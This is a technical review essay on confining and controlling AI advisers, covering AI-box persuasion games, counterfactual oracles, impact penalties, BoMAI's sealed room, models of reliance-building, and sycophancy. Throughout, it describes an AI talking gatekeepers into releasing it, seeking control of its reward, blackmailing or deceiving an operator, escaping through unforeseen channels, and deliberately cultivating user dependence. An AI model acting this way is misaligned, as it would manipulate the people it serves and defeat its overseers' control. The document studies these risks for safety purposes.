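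The companion paper also argues that a confined AI would still have its most dangerous tool, persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this by playing a boxed AI in conversation with people who played its gatekeepers. Each gatekeeper would get ten dollars for keeping him in, and three of the five let him out. Five informal games are weak evidence about how often persuasion would work, but they show that text can be enough. An oracle might also become so useful that nobody would dare to switch it off. Restricting its answers to a few permitted words would slow it down, but the number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the consequences, as the shopkeeper's "buy" showed.

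Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, in which the AI can give at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Any sufficiently capable AI that maximises its reward will then give such an answer. They change the reward so that the AI gains nothing by doing so, rather than trying to find the dangerous answer and block it.

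### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Their design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows.

1. Somebody asks about a quantity F that an automatic system can check later, such as whether depositors will start a run on a certain bank by Friday.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A chance event decides what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does a person read the answer.
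4. Occasionally the system hides the answer for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits until Friday, records what happened, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Write E for the erasure, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the true average of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. With this rule, the oracle's expected reward is

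P(E) × [ −variance(F | E) − (mean(F | E) − o)² ].

Since nobody reads an erased answer, o can't change the mean or variance of F in those cases. The oracle can only affect the last term, and it does best by setting o = mean(F | E), its honest estimate of F when nobody reads the answer. If someone reads the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading them to release it.

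Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run by Friday if nobody publishes a forecast. Its depositors ignore any forecast up to 20%, but a higher one makes them panic and raises the chance to 97%. An ordinary oracle is rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts, measured here by squared error, with a run counted as 1 and no run as 0. Its expected error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if it publishes 5% and 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291 if it publishes 97%. The second error is smaller because the forecast makes depositors panic, and a 97% chance of a run is closer to certainty than a 5% chance. The oracle therefore has an incentive to cause a run that probably wouldn't have happened without a forecast.

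The counterfactual oracle publishes 5%, and the depositors stay calm. But a weaker bank has a 30% chance of a run if nobody publishes anything, and when the oracle publishes that figure, the depositors panic.

| Chance of a run with no forecast | Ordinary oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Publishes 97%; the chance becomes 97% | Publishes 5%; the chance stays at 5% |
| 30% | Publishes 97%; the chance becomes 97% | Publishes 30%; the chance becomes 97% |

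In the second row, the counterfactual oracle gains nothing from a run, and its forecast is an honest estimate of what would happen if no one saw it. Publishing that estimate still causes the run. The scoring rule changes which forecast scores best, but not how depositors react to each forecast. Noninterference from the forecast to the run therefore fails, as it does with the ordinary oracle.

### Conditions on the question

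Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument depends on several conditions in the world outside the oracle. The automatic system that checks the answers must resist manipulation, because it sees even the erased ones. The question must also be one that events will settle even if no one reads the answer. "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful reply only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure.

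People must also avoid replacing an erased answer. For example, a regulator might find that the system has erased the forecast for the weaker bank, ask a second oracle, and publish its answer of 30%, causing depositors to panic. If the first oracle can predict this, its best estimate for the cases in which its own answer is erased rises from 30% to close to 97%, because people would read the second oracle's answer in those cases. The first oracle would then publish about 97% whenever no erasure happened, because its score would again depend on how people react to a published forecast.

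The oracle learns slowly under these rules because it gets feedback only when the system erases an answer. If the system erases one answer in a hundred and the regulator asks one question a day, the oracle gets fewer than four scores a year. Erasing more answers would speed up learning but leave the regulator without a forecast more often. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure, with the scores added together, so the regulator could ask about every bank in the country at once.

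### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If the public saw it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. The design should produce this result, because the network was predicting profits in a world where the forecast stayed hidden.

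Someone who wants forecasts to come true after publication needs a different target. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. It uses D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes after a model with parameters θ is deployed. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on its D(θ). It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is scored on the outcomes that follow its own deployment.

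Suppose that depositors at another bank withdraw an average of 2 + 0.5θ million pounds after a regulator publishes a forecast of θ million. The stable forecast is the one that comes true on average:

θ = 2 + 0.5θ, so θ = 4.

A regulator could reach 4 without knowing the formula by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the average withdrawals it produced. A forecast of 2 leads to average withdrawals of 3, a forecast of 3 leads to 3.5, and each further revision halves the remaining distance to 4. This works because depositors respond only moderately. If withdrawals averaged 2 + 1.5θ, the same procedure would give forecasts of 2, 5, 9.5 and so on, without settling. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

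If publishing nothing has the same effect as publishing zero, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 2 here, and withdrawals would then be 3. The stable forecast of 4 is accurate, but publishing it doubles withdrawals from 2 to 4. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the stable forecast for the company that would have made 6 is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The regulator's records would not reveal this influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that nobody can refute a stable predictor's optimality using the data it induces. So if an oracle's published forecasts keep coming true, the oracle may be well informed, or its readers may be making the forecasts true. Telling the difference would require withholding some forecasts at random, as the erasures do.

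A stable model also isn't necessarily optimal, which matters for an AI's incentives. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to a model with the highest average error. A simple example is a festival whose chance of selling out is 0.2 + 0.6p after someone publishes a forecast of p.

| Published forecast | Chance of selling out | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
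| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Retraining leads to the stable forecast of 50%, which has the largest error of any forecast. An oracle that accounts for its own influence has a smaller error if it publishes 0% or 100%. Both forecasts are wrong, but each makes the outcome more predictable. Retraining on past outcomes doesn't train the oracle to publish these forecasts, but rewarding it for the accuracy of its published forecasts does, if it can predict how readers will respond.

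Some forecasts are meant to influence their readers. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast about the spread of a disease that leads to drastic public-health measures and later looks mistaken because the measures worked. A health officer deciding whether to act wants to know what will happen if nobody responds to the forecast, which is what the counterfactual oracle is designed to predict. A noninterference policy would make the forecast useless by preventing it from changing what people do.

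If people will read every answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies. They say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, because it is then determining the outcome more than describing it. Questions about banks and share prices often carry this risk, while a question about the next eclipse does not.

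### An impact penalty that leaves out the message

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to limit an AI's effects on the world directly. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. To define impact, they compare a world in which a signal switches the AI on, which they call X, with one in which a rare fault blocks the signal, ¬X. Millions or billions of variables describe each world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of their values.

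This penalty does apply to what people do after reading, which makes it hard to use. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that even news that the AI had acted might spread and affect economic policy or the development of AI. An AI that must avoid all such effects may have no middle option between doing nothing and having a large impact, however carefully its designers set μ.

Their simplest remedy is to exclude the AI's message, O, from the penalty:

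R = max over w of | P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O) |.

V_w stands for the values of all the variables in world w. When the AI is off, another device sends a random message, which has a tiny chance of being O. The formula therefore compares two worlds containing the same message, one where the AI wrote it and one where it arose by chance. Suppose O is "sell your shares" and readers respond by causing a crash. The crash happens in both worlds, so it adds nothing to R. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that this "does not make the message O itself safe". The rule discourages the AI from doing anything besides sending O, so the remaining risk comes from the message.

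They also propose excluding a result instead of the message. An AI recommends one of a thousand shares, or a random device chooses if the AI is off. If the chosen share outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The AI must then keep the world similar to one in which a random choice won, a one-in-a-thousand event. This limits the side effects of the advice, since a world in which the AI also persuaded its readers to hand over their company would look very different from one with a lucky guess. Somebody must choose an announcement that chance could plausibly have brought about, which is easier for shares than for advice about running the company.

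### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, a design that puts the reader inside the box with the AI. BoMAI learns from rewards that a human operator gives it. A very capable AI that learns this way might eventually try to take control of whatever supplies the reward, and to get power over people so that they couldn't take that control back. Cohen and colleagues wanted a design in which such power would be useless to the AI.

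The computer and the operator share a locked room that information cannot leave. At each step the AI displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens, and all remaining steps count as zero reward. A time limit ends the episode if the operator never presses the button. The AI chooses its text only to maximise the reward for the current episode, and that reward is final before the operator can do anything outside the room.

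A causal graph of this arrangement has an arrow from the AI's text to the state of the room and one from the room to the reward. The operator can leave and return between episodes, so arrows also run from the room to the outside world and back. The text can therefore affect the outside world, which can affect later episodes, but no path leads from the text through the outside world to the current episode's reward.

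For an information-flow policy, the important path runs from the text to the outside world, and noninterference requires a design to cut it. Cohen and colleagues leave that path in place and cut the return path, from the outside world to the reward. The counterfactual oracle does the same by giving zero reward for any answer that somebody reads. Under either design, an AI can change the world through its readers but has no reason to prefer one change to another.

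Unlike the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI has a reason to influence the person in the room. The operator decides the reward, so the AI does well by impressing the operator. Cohen and colleagues say that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal.

### Favouring a frozen outside world

The causal graph describes the real situation, but the AI acts on its own world model, a program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards. If that model is false, the AI could still have a reason to seek power. Cohen and colleagues warn that one cannot infer good behaviour from a causal graph with good properties.

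In their example, one world model predicts that the AI receives the reward the operator types, and another predicts that it receives whatever number the computer's memory holds. The two models agree on every observation as long as nobody has altered the memory, so more such data would not show the AI which model is right. Under the second model, the AI might gain by tricking the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that ends with somebody changing the number.

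BoMAI therefore starts with a preference for some models over others. Each model is a simple abstract computer with two working memories, an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes and one of ℓ cells that it uses during an episode. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so models with more cells start with less weight. A model needs cells to keep track of the room during the episode, and it needs more if it also calculates how the outside world is changing. It can avoid needing the extra cells by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, then using the unlimited memory to update its picture of the outside world. An AI that plans with such a model expects to gain nothing from the outside world during the episode.

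With β = 0.1, for example, a model that needs five more cells than another starts with a hundred-thousandth of the other's weight, other things being equal. If the two models predict every observation equally well, that ratio never changes. At the start of each episode, the AI selects the most probable model and plans with it.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something in the real world that doesn't depend, by way of outside events, on what the AI did in that episode. Their safety theorem, Eventual Benignity, is

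as β → 0, P(from some episode onward, every selected model is benign) → 1.

The proof has three parts:

- As the AI gains experience, the model it selects eventually predicts its future observations and rewards almost perfectly, given how it behaves.
- A small enough β makes it very likely that the selected model eventually uses no more episode memory than a perfectly accurate model of the environment.
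- The Space Requirements Assumption states that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more episode memory than that perfectly accurate model.

A model that wasn't benign would therefore be too large for the AI to keep selecting. The theorem only describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't give the number of episodes required or a value of β that a designer could use. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, but an operator who has been reading the AI's text could do so after leaving the room.

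### Testing the assumption

The Space Requirements Assumption formalises the idea that simulating a room and the world around it takes more memory than simulating the room alone. This is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues do not prove it, and the assumption covers every accurate model, including strange ones no one has thought of. They looked for supporting evidence in a public ranking of AI agents that play simple games and control simulated robots. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task.

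Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks. A pendulum with three variables needed a width of 8, and two walking robots with 24 variables each needed 400 and 1,600. But a car on a hill, with only two variables, needed 20, and one robot needed four times the width of the other, so difficulty probably matters as well as size. In the journal version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen and colleagues say that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They suggest testing pairs of tasks in which one environment contains the other, which would be closer to a room within a world.

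BoMAI's designers concede that nobody could run it, because it would have to simulate the entire world and compare that simulation with a huge number of alternatives. They hope its design will transfer to AI systems that people can build, but the theorem is about this one algorithm and wouldn't transfer automatically.

There is only an informal argument for the period before the limit. According to this argument, the AI learns early, perhaps while a human mentor is choosing its actions, that it gets no more reward after the door opens. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

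### Walls and unknown channels

The argument about incentives also depends on physically isolating the operator. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal screen that blocks radio waves. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but not reach the machine. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues judge the risk to be smaller than that of working as a coal miner or an astronaut, and the cost to be within the budget of a nation or a large company.

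Sound is the hardest channel to close, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. The proposed solution is to damp vibrations in the support and add enough random noise to mask what remains. The proposal also covers neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. In principle, a detector outside could locate the operator by the neutrinos that a human body stops, but a body stops only about one every few years.

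Their calculation assumes that information can travel only through vibrations in matter, moving pieces of matter, light, and gravitational waves. That list may be incomplete, and an AI that understood physics better than its designers might discover a channel they did not know to block. BoMAI's lack of a reason to reach the outside world does not rule this out, since it depends on the room being sealed.

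A channel that let information out would undo the design only if outside events could also influence the reward before the episode ended, for example through an accomplice's message to the operator. A perfectly accurate model would then include that influence and would no longer be benign. A non-benign model would therefore not have to use more memory than the accurate one, so the Space Requirements Assumption would be false and the theorem would no longer apply.

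### After the door opens

The theorem covers the AI's motives, not the quality of its advice. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing solutions, and correct ones only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. An operator might ask for a plan to rescue a failing company, give the best-looking plan a high reward, and then leave to carry it out. The AI breaks ties arbitrarily. If it is equally likely to choose any of 20 equally convincing plans, and three of them would bankrupt the company, the operator leaves with a ruinous plan 15% of the time. The risk is greater if the ruinous plans look better, perhaps because their costs are hidden, since the AI would then prefer them even though it has no interest in the company's fate.

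Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this kind of deception by trial and error, since an AI with no ambitions outside the room will not use it to take over. They suggest that operators who discover a flaw in one solution could return and ask the AI for the best argument against the next one. This works for mistakes that operators can notice and undo, but it helps less if the operator has already bankrupted the company.

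Two variants in the 2021 paper aim for correct answers. In one, two AIs share the room and argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question until the operator decides. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The hope is that false arguments will convince the operator less often when a capable opponent is trying to expose them.

The other variant rewards an AI for improving the operator's predictions. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and types the probability that it will happen. If the operator says 80% and the event happens, the AI's score is the logarithm of 0.8, about −0.22. If the operator says 20% and it happens, the score is about −1.61. This scoring could give the AI an incentive to make events match the operator's predictions, so the AI forecasts the record of outcomes as a sequence that its text cannot affect. It therefore ignores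 any influence it may have on the outcome, as with an erased answer. The operator may still leave the room and help to bring the event about.

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than deception. The AI could threaten damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it doesn't care what happens there, it would have no incentive to call off the threat. They reply that BoMAI can affect the world only by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or not. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing outside, so the threat would not be credible. But doing nothing also means not using the AI's advice, including the plan they entered the room to get.

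## A model of advice in which reliance grows with use

The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI leave an AI with nothing to gain from what its readers do later. But chatbot developers train their systems partly on users' ratings, and people who already rely on a chatbot may rate it more kindly. The shopkeeper followed an AI's message three times in ten, and her reliance, ε, stayed the same however often she took advice. Oberman (2026) lets ε change with use in the August preprint *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, and asks whether a safeguard set before deployment still limits the harm after the person and the adviser have been talking for a while.

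### Two equations

In each round, the AI sends a message, m_t, and the person acts. Write x_t for the state of the person's affairs and ε_t for their reliance. The next state follows

x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) T₀(· | x_t) + ε_t D(· | x_t, m_t).

T₀ gives the probabilities of the possible next states if the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives them if the person does what the message directs. Reliance follows

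ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) ε_t + η(m_t)(1 − ε_t).

Here η(m_t) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and messages that flatter or encourage dependence have a high η. The factor (1 − ε_t) is the room left for growth, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If ε is 0.3, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the next value of ε is 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355. If the AI keeps sending messages with the same η, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

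Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the route alone. The second equation only partly fits this story, because the driver came to rely on the assistant for its good directions, but η does not depend on the quality of the advice. Oberman calls the equation a caricature and says he left quality out so that his guarantees would hold however good or bad the advice is.

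### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure whatever the adviser says. For a utility function u, which scores each round between 0 and 1, he defines

W_u(x, ε) = max over the person's plans of min over the AI's messages of V_u.

V_u is the expected total score, with each round counting γ times as much as the one before it. In rounds when the person doesn't comply, they follow their own plan, which can depend on events but not on the messages. The calculation holds ε at its current value.

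Suppose Iris can spend each evening practising the violin, which she values at 1, or watching videos, which she values at 0. Left alone, she always practises. If her AI always recommends videos, she practises with probability 1 − ε, which is also the most she can guarantee herself. If the AI is kind and always recommends practice, she practises every evening, but her guarantee is still 1 − ε, because the AI could switch to videos tomorrow. Oberman takes this idea, that "kindness does not restore the guarantee", from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if they never use it.

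Noninterference fails for Iris at any ε above zero, so it can't distinguish slight dependence from total dependence. Her guarantee can. Oberman's monotonicity lemma states that for every utility function,

W_u(x, ε′) ≤ W_u(x, ε) whenever ε′ ≥ ε.

More reliance never raises what a person can guarantee, whatever they want, because the AI keeps all its old options and gains new ones. Suppose Iris's reliance rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The AI can recreate the old situation by sending its old messages 40% of the time and otherwise recommending whatever she would have done anyway. Its old messages then direct her in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of all rounds, as before.

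This argument depends on the echo assumption: for anything the person could do, the AI has a message, or a random mixture of messages, that directs the same action with the same results. Without it the lemma can fail. For example, if the AI could only recommend videos but its goal were to get Iris to practise, more reliance would make that goal harder to achieve. Oberman considers the assumption realistic for a language model, which can write any text up to some length.

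He also limits how much a given level of reliance can cost. If V_alone is what the person could achieve with no adviser, then

0 ≤ V_alone − W_u ≤ ε / (1 − γ)².

In each round, the messages can redirect at most a share ε of the probability. One bad turn can lose everything from then on, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), and summing over the rounds adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)². The total loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) in any case, so this limit is informative only when ε is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 5 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.95 and the same ε, it is 20, which is already the largest possible loss.

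Iris's loss in the second case is only 1 out of 20, since a wasted evening doesn't affect the next one. The general limit is much higher because it also has to cover advice with lasting effects, such as a recommendation to sign a bad contract.

### When building reliance pays

To study the AI's incentives, Oberman uses a simpler version in which only ε changes. In each round the AI either answers plainly, which builds no reliance, or sends a cultivating message, which builds reliance but is slightly less useful. Its reward is the user's approval,

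r = q + αε,

where q is the approval that the content earns and αε is the extra approval from a user who no longer second-guesses the answers. A cultivating message earns c less than a plain answer.

Suppose reliance doesn't fade. A cultivating message costs c now and raises reliance by η(1 − ε) in every later round, so it pays when

αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c.

Solving for ε gives the level at which the AI stops:

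ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ).

Oberman proves that the best policy is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches ε̂ and to answer plainly after that. If γ is at most c/(αη + c), the AI never cultivates.

In his example, α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01. At γ = 0.95, the first cultivating message adds 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 to later approval, almost twice c. This gain shrinks as reliance grows, and it equals c at ε = 0.474.

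| γ | Reliance at which the AI stops | Cultivating messages, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Never cultivates | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.474 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.899 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 459 |

The user and the approval weights are the same in every row, and only γ differs. Oberman interprets γ as the length and memory of the relationship. Testers could therefore find no sign of cultivation in short conversations with a model that would cultivate when used as a long-term assistant.

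Economists have described similar behaviour by firms whose customers find it costly to switch. These firms charge little at first to win customers and more once the customers are locked in. Oberman also compares his model with Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction, in which past consumption builds up a habit. In that theory, impatient people are more prone to addiction because the addict does the planning, whereas in Oberman's model the AI does the planning and builds dependence if it is patient.

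The incentive disappears if α is zero. A counterfactual oracle receives no reward for answers that people read, so in this model it would have no reason to encourage reliance, although readers might still come to trust it because it was accurate.

### A check that no message can fail

Suppose a regulator wants to approve an adviser before release. The regulator limits how far any one message may shift the probabilities of what the person being advised does and what happens next, and sets this limit equal to the person's current reliance. It also confirms that reliance is low on the day of release.

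Every message passes, however manipulative it is. By the first equation, a message changes the person's behaviour only in the share ε of cases in which they comply, so it can't shift any probability by more than ε.

The limit also loosens as Iris's reliance grows. If she starts with no reliance, the AI's first message can't change her evening. After 64 cultivating messages, her reliance is 0.474, and a message that lowers her chance of practising from 100% to 53% passes the same check.

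A fixed limit on the shift would stop that later message but not the messages that built the reliance, because a cultivating message can recommend exactly what the person was already going to do. For example, the AI could praise Iris for deciding to practise tonight and ask her to report back tomorrow. This would increase her reliance without changing what she does tonight.

Oberman also proves that knowing the reliance at release is not enough to calculate a useful limit on the loss. For any proposed limit, there is a γ at which the AI's stopping level exceeds it. In the example, the claim that Iris will never lose more than 90% of her guarantee fails for any γ above about 0.9901. The theorem doesn't imply that every deployment leads to such a large loss, but it does rule out certificates that leave out how long the relationship will last.

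### Caps and resets

Oberman divides a person's loss since deployment into separate parts:

loss = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit.

Displacement is the damage steering has already done, such as a contract the person has signed. Channel loss is what the person can no longer guarantee because of their current reliance. The credit is for an adviser that is in fact helping. He then compares a one-time certificate with two safeguards that operate throughout the relationship. A cap keeps ε below a fixed level, ε̄, whatever happens in the conversation. A reset returns ε to a starting level every τ rounds.

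| Safeguard | Channel loss | Incentive to cultivate | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time certificate | No useful limit | Unchanged | No limit |
| Cap at ε̄ | At most ε̄/(1 − γ)² | Remains if the cap leaves room for growth | No limit |
| Reset every τ rounds | No general limit | Disappears if sessions are short enough | No limit |

A company could approximate a cap by showing its staff the AI's advice on only one decision in twenty, chosen at random. At most 5% of decisions could then follow the advice, as long as the staff didn't apply what they had read to the other nineteen. The cap's limit on channel loss holds for any AI, even a hostile one.

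The cap doesn't prevent displacement, as Oberman shows with a two-state world. The good state is worth 1 per round, the bad state is worth 0, and nobody can leave the bad state. The AI always steers towards the bad state. With a cap of 0.05, the chance that the person is still in the good state after t rounds is 0.95^t. That is 60% after 10 rounds, 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100, even though the AI never exceeds the cap.

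The expected loss, valued from the day of deployment with γ = 0.9, is only 3.1 out of 10, which is within the limit of 5, because discounting gives the later rounds little weight. Someone who assesses the person's position at round 100 will find almost everything gone. Both calculations are correct, so a designer who reports the first should also report the second.

The reset works on the AI's motives. A cultivating message pays for itself only if enough rounds remain in the session, which in the model requires

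τ > 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ.

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is about 15.6. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round affects 14 later rounds and gains 0.0973 in extra approval, just less than the 0.1 it gives up. In a 16-round session, it affects 15 later rounds and gains 0.1020. The best policy therefore cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round sessions.

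The change is less dramatic than it sounds. Applying Oberman's formulas to longer sessions gives the following results.

| Rounds per session | Cultivating messages | Reliance built by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 27 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.42 |

Misjudging the threshold by a few rounds would do little harm in this example, but misjudging the other parameters is a larger risk. If cultivating messages built reliance ten times as fast (η = 0.1), the threshold would fall to about 2 rounds. If they reduced approval by half as much, with η still at 0.01, it would fall to about 7.

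The reset also protects only against an AI that pursues approval and calculates well. An AI that cultivated in every round for some other reason could raise reliance to 13% by the last round of a 15-round session with η = 0.01, and to 77% with η = 0.1. Like the cap, the reset does not reverse earlier steering. In the two-state world, the AI can rebuild its influence in each session, and the person eventually ends up in the bad state permanently.

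Oberman describes a reset as a memory wipe, but deleting the AI's record of a conversation doesn't delete the user's habit of trusting the AI. His result on incentives assumes that reliance returns to zero. If even 6% of the added reliance survived each reset, a cultivating message in a 15-round session would gain the AI about 0.003 more in the next session, enough to bring the total gain just above the loss from sending it. BoMAI avoids this problem because the AI's reward is final when the session ends, so later sessions can't add to it.

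Both safeguards also make the AI less useful. A cap limits good advice as much as bad advice, and a reset discards whatever the assistant has learned about the person.

### Readers who form their own plans

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the preprint yet, but other researchers have modelled some of the effects that Oberman leaves out. The most important for confinement is that readers can think about a message instead of obeying or ignoring it. A driver who is told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

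Oberman shows that people who use what they read can guarantee at least as much as people who don't, since they can always ignore it. Whether their guarantee also falls steadily as reliance grows is an open question. But this concerns the best plan a person could follow, and reasoning from an AI's messages can also mislead people.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who reasons perfectly from what a chatbot tells her. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and at the start she thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. Each round has four steps.

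1. She voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with the probabilities she currently gives them.
2. The chatbot receives two new facts. In the simulation vaccines are safe, so each fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 and towards danger with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is impartial, it picks one at random. If it is sycophantic, it picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and it may invent a fact.
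4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was sycophantic in every round. The chatbot only agreed with her and did not aim to convince her of anything, so the belief she became confident in depended on her early opinions.

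Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts lowered the rate, but not to that of an impartial chatbot. When the user says "dangerous", a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can offer a supporting fact in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds, while an impartial one would report such a fact in only 40%. The user treats each fact as an unbiased sample that shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more facts for danger than for safety, her confidence has risen from 50% to over 99%.

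Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often. She did much better, and she soon detected a chatbot that flattered her constantly. But a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Sycophantic chatbots that told only the truth misled her more often than ones that made things up, perhaps because selection among true facts is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues treat their simulated ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist sycophancy.

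This user never follows an instruction. If she cancels a vaccination, she acts on her own conclusion, which in Oberman's equations belongs to the part of her behaviour that the AI doesn't direct. Her reliance could be zero throughout. A cap on ε would not protect her, and neither would any safeguard that counts only how often people do as they are told.

### Readers who lose a skill

Oberman's model also keeps the person's unaided ability constant, although the driver in his own example could no longer find her way. He notes that a reset would restore ε but not the lost skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this loss with two equations, in which a dot marks a rate of change:

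θ̇ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

ṗ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²].

Here θ is the person's skill and θ_a the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. The person's skill grows with practice and decays with delegation at a rate set by Δ. Whenever the AI makes smaller errors than the person, delegation grows at a speed set by κ.

If p never changes, skill settles at a single level. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates a third of their tasks ends up at a skill of 0.5. If p responds to results, the person ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation, depending on the starting point. For example, if two people each begin by delegating a third of their tasks to an AI of skill 0.5, the one who starts at a skill of 0.4 loses all skill, and the one who starts at 0.6 reaches full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.7, both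 lose all skill.

The AI in this model doesn't choose its messages and has no goal, so removing an incentive to cultivate reliance would not help. Huang and Vishnoi examine three remedies on the person's side. People could cut back their use faster when the AI does worse than they do, delegating could be made less rewarding, or a teacher could penalise AI-generated work that is detected. Each remedy lets people keep their skill from a wider range of starting points.

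Oberman expects neither a cap nor a reset to limit the loss of skill, but a cap would limit it under Huang and Vishnoi's equations. Someone who never delegated more than 5% of their tasks would end up with a skill of at least 0.90 when Δ = 2. The model isn't calibrated to data, and Huang and Vishnoi present it as a guide to the possible patterns, not their size.

### Parameters without measurements

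Oberman leaves changes in a person's preferences to future work. In his model, Iris always values practice at 1. If months of recommendations led her to prefer videos, she would watch them by her own choice, and a modeler who kept her original preferences would have to decide whether to count that as a loss.

His limits also apply to one relationship at a time. Oberman points out that the people who enforce a cap probably use AI advisers themselves, so the cap may not stay independent of the influence it is supposed to limit. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a community in which people learn from experience when to check an AI's answers and watch what their peers do. Depending on how experience and peer behavior combine, the community either keeps a sensible level of trust or slides into accepting answers unchecked. These conclusions are qualitative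 and would need testing in experiments with groups.

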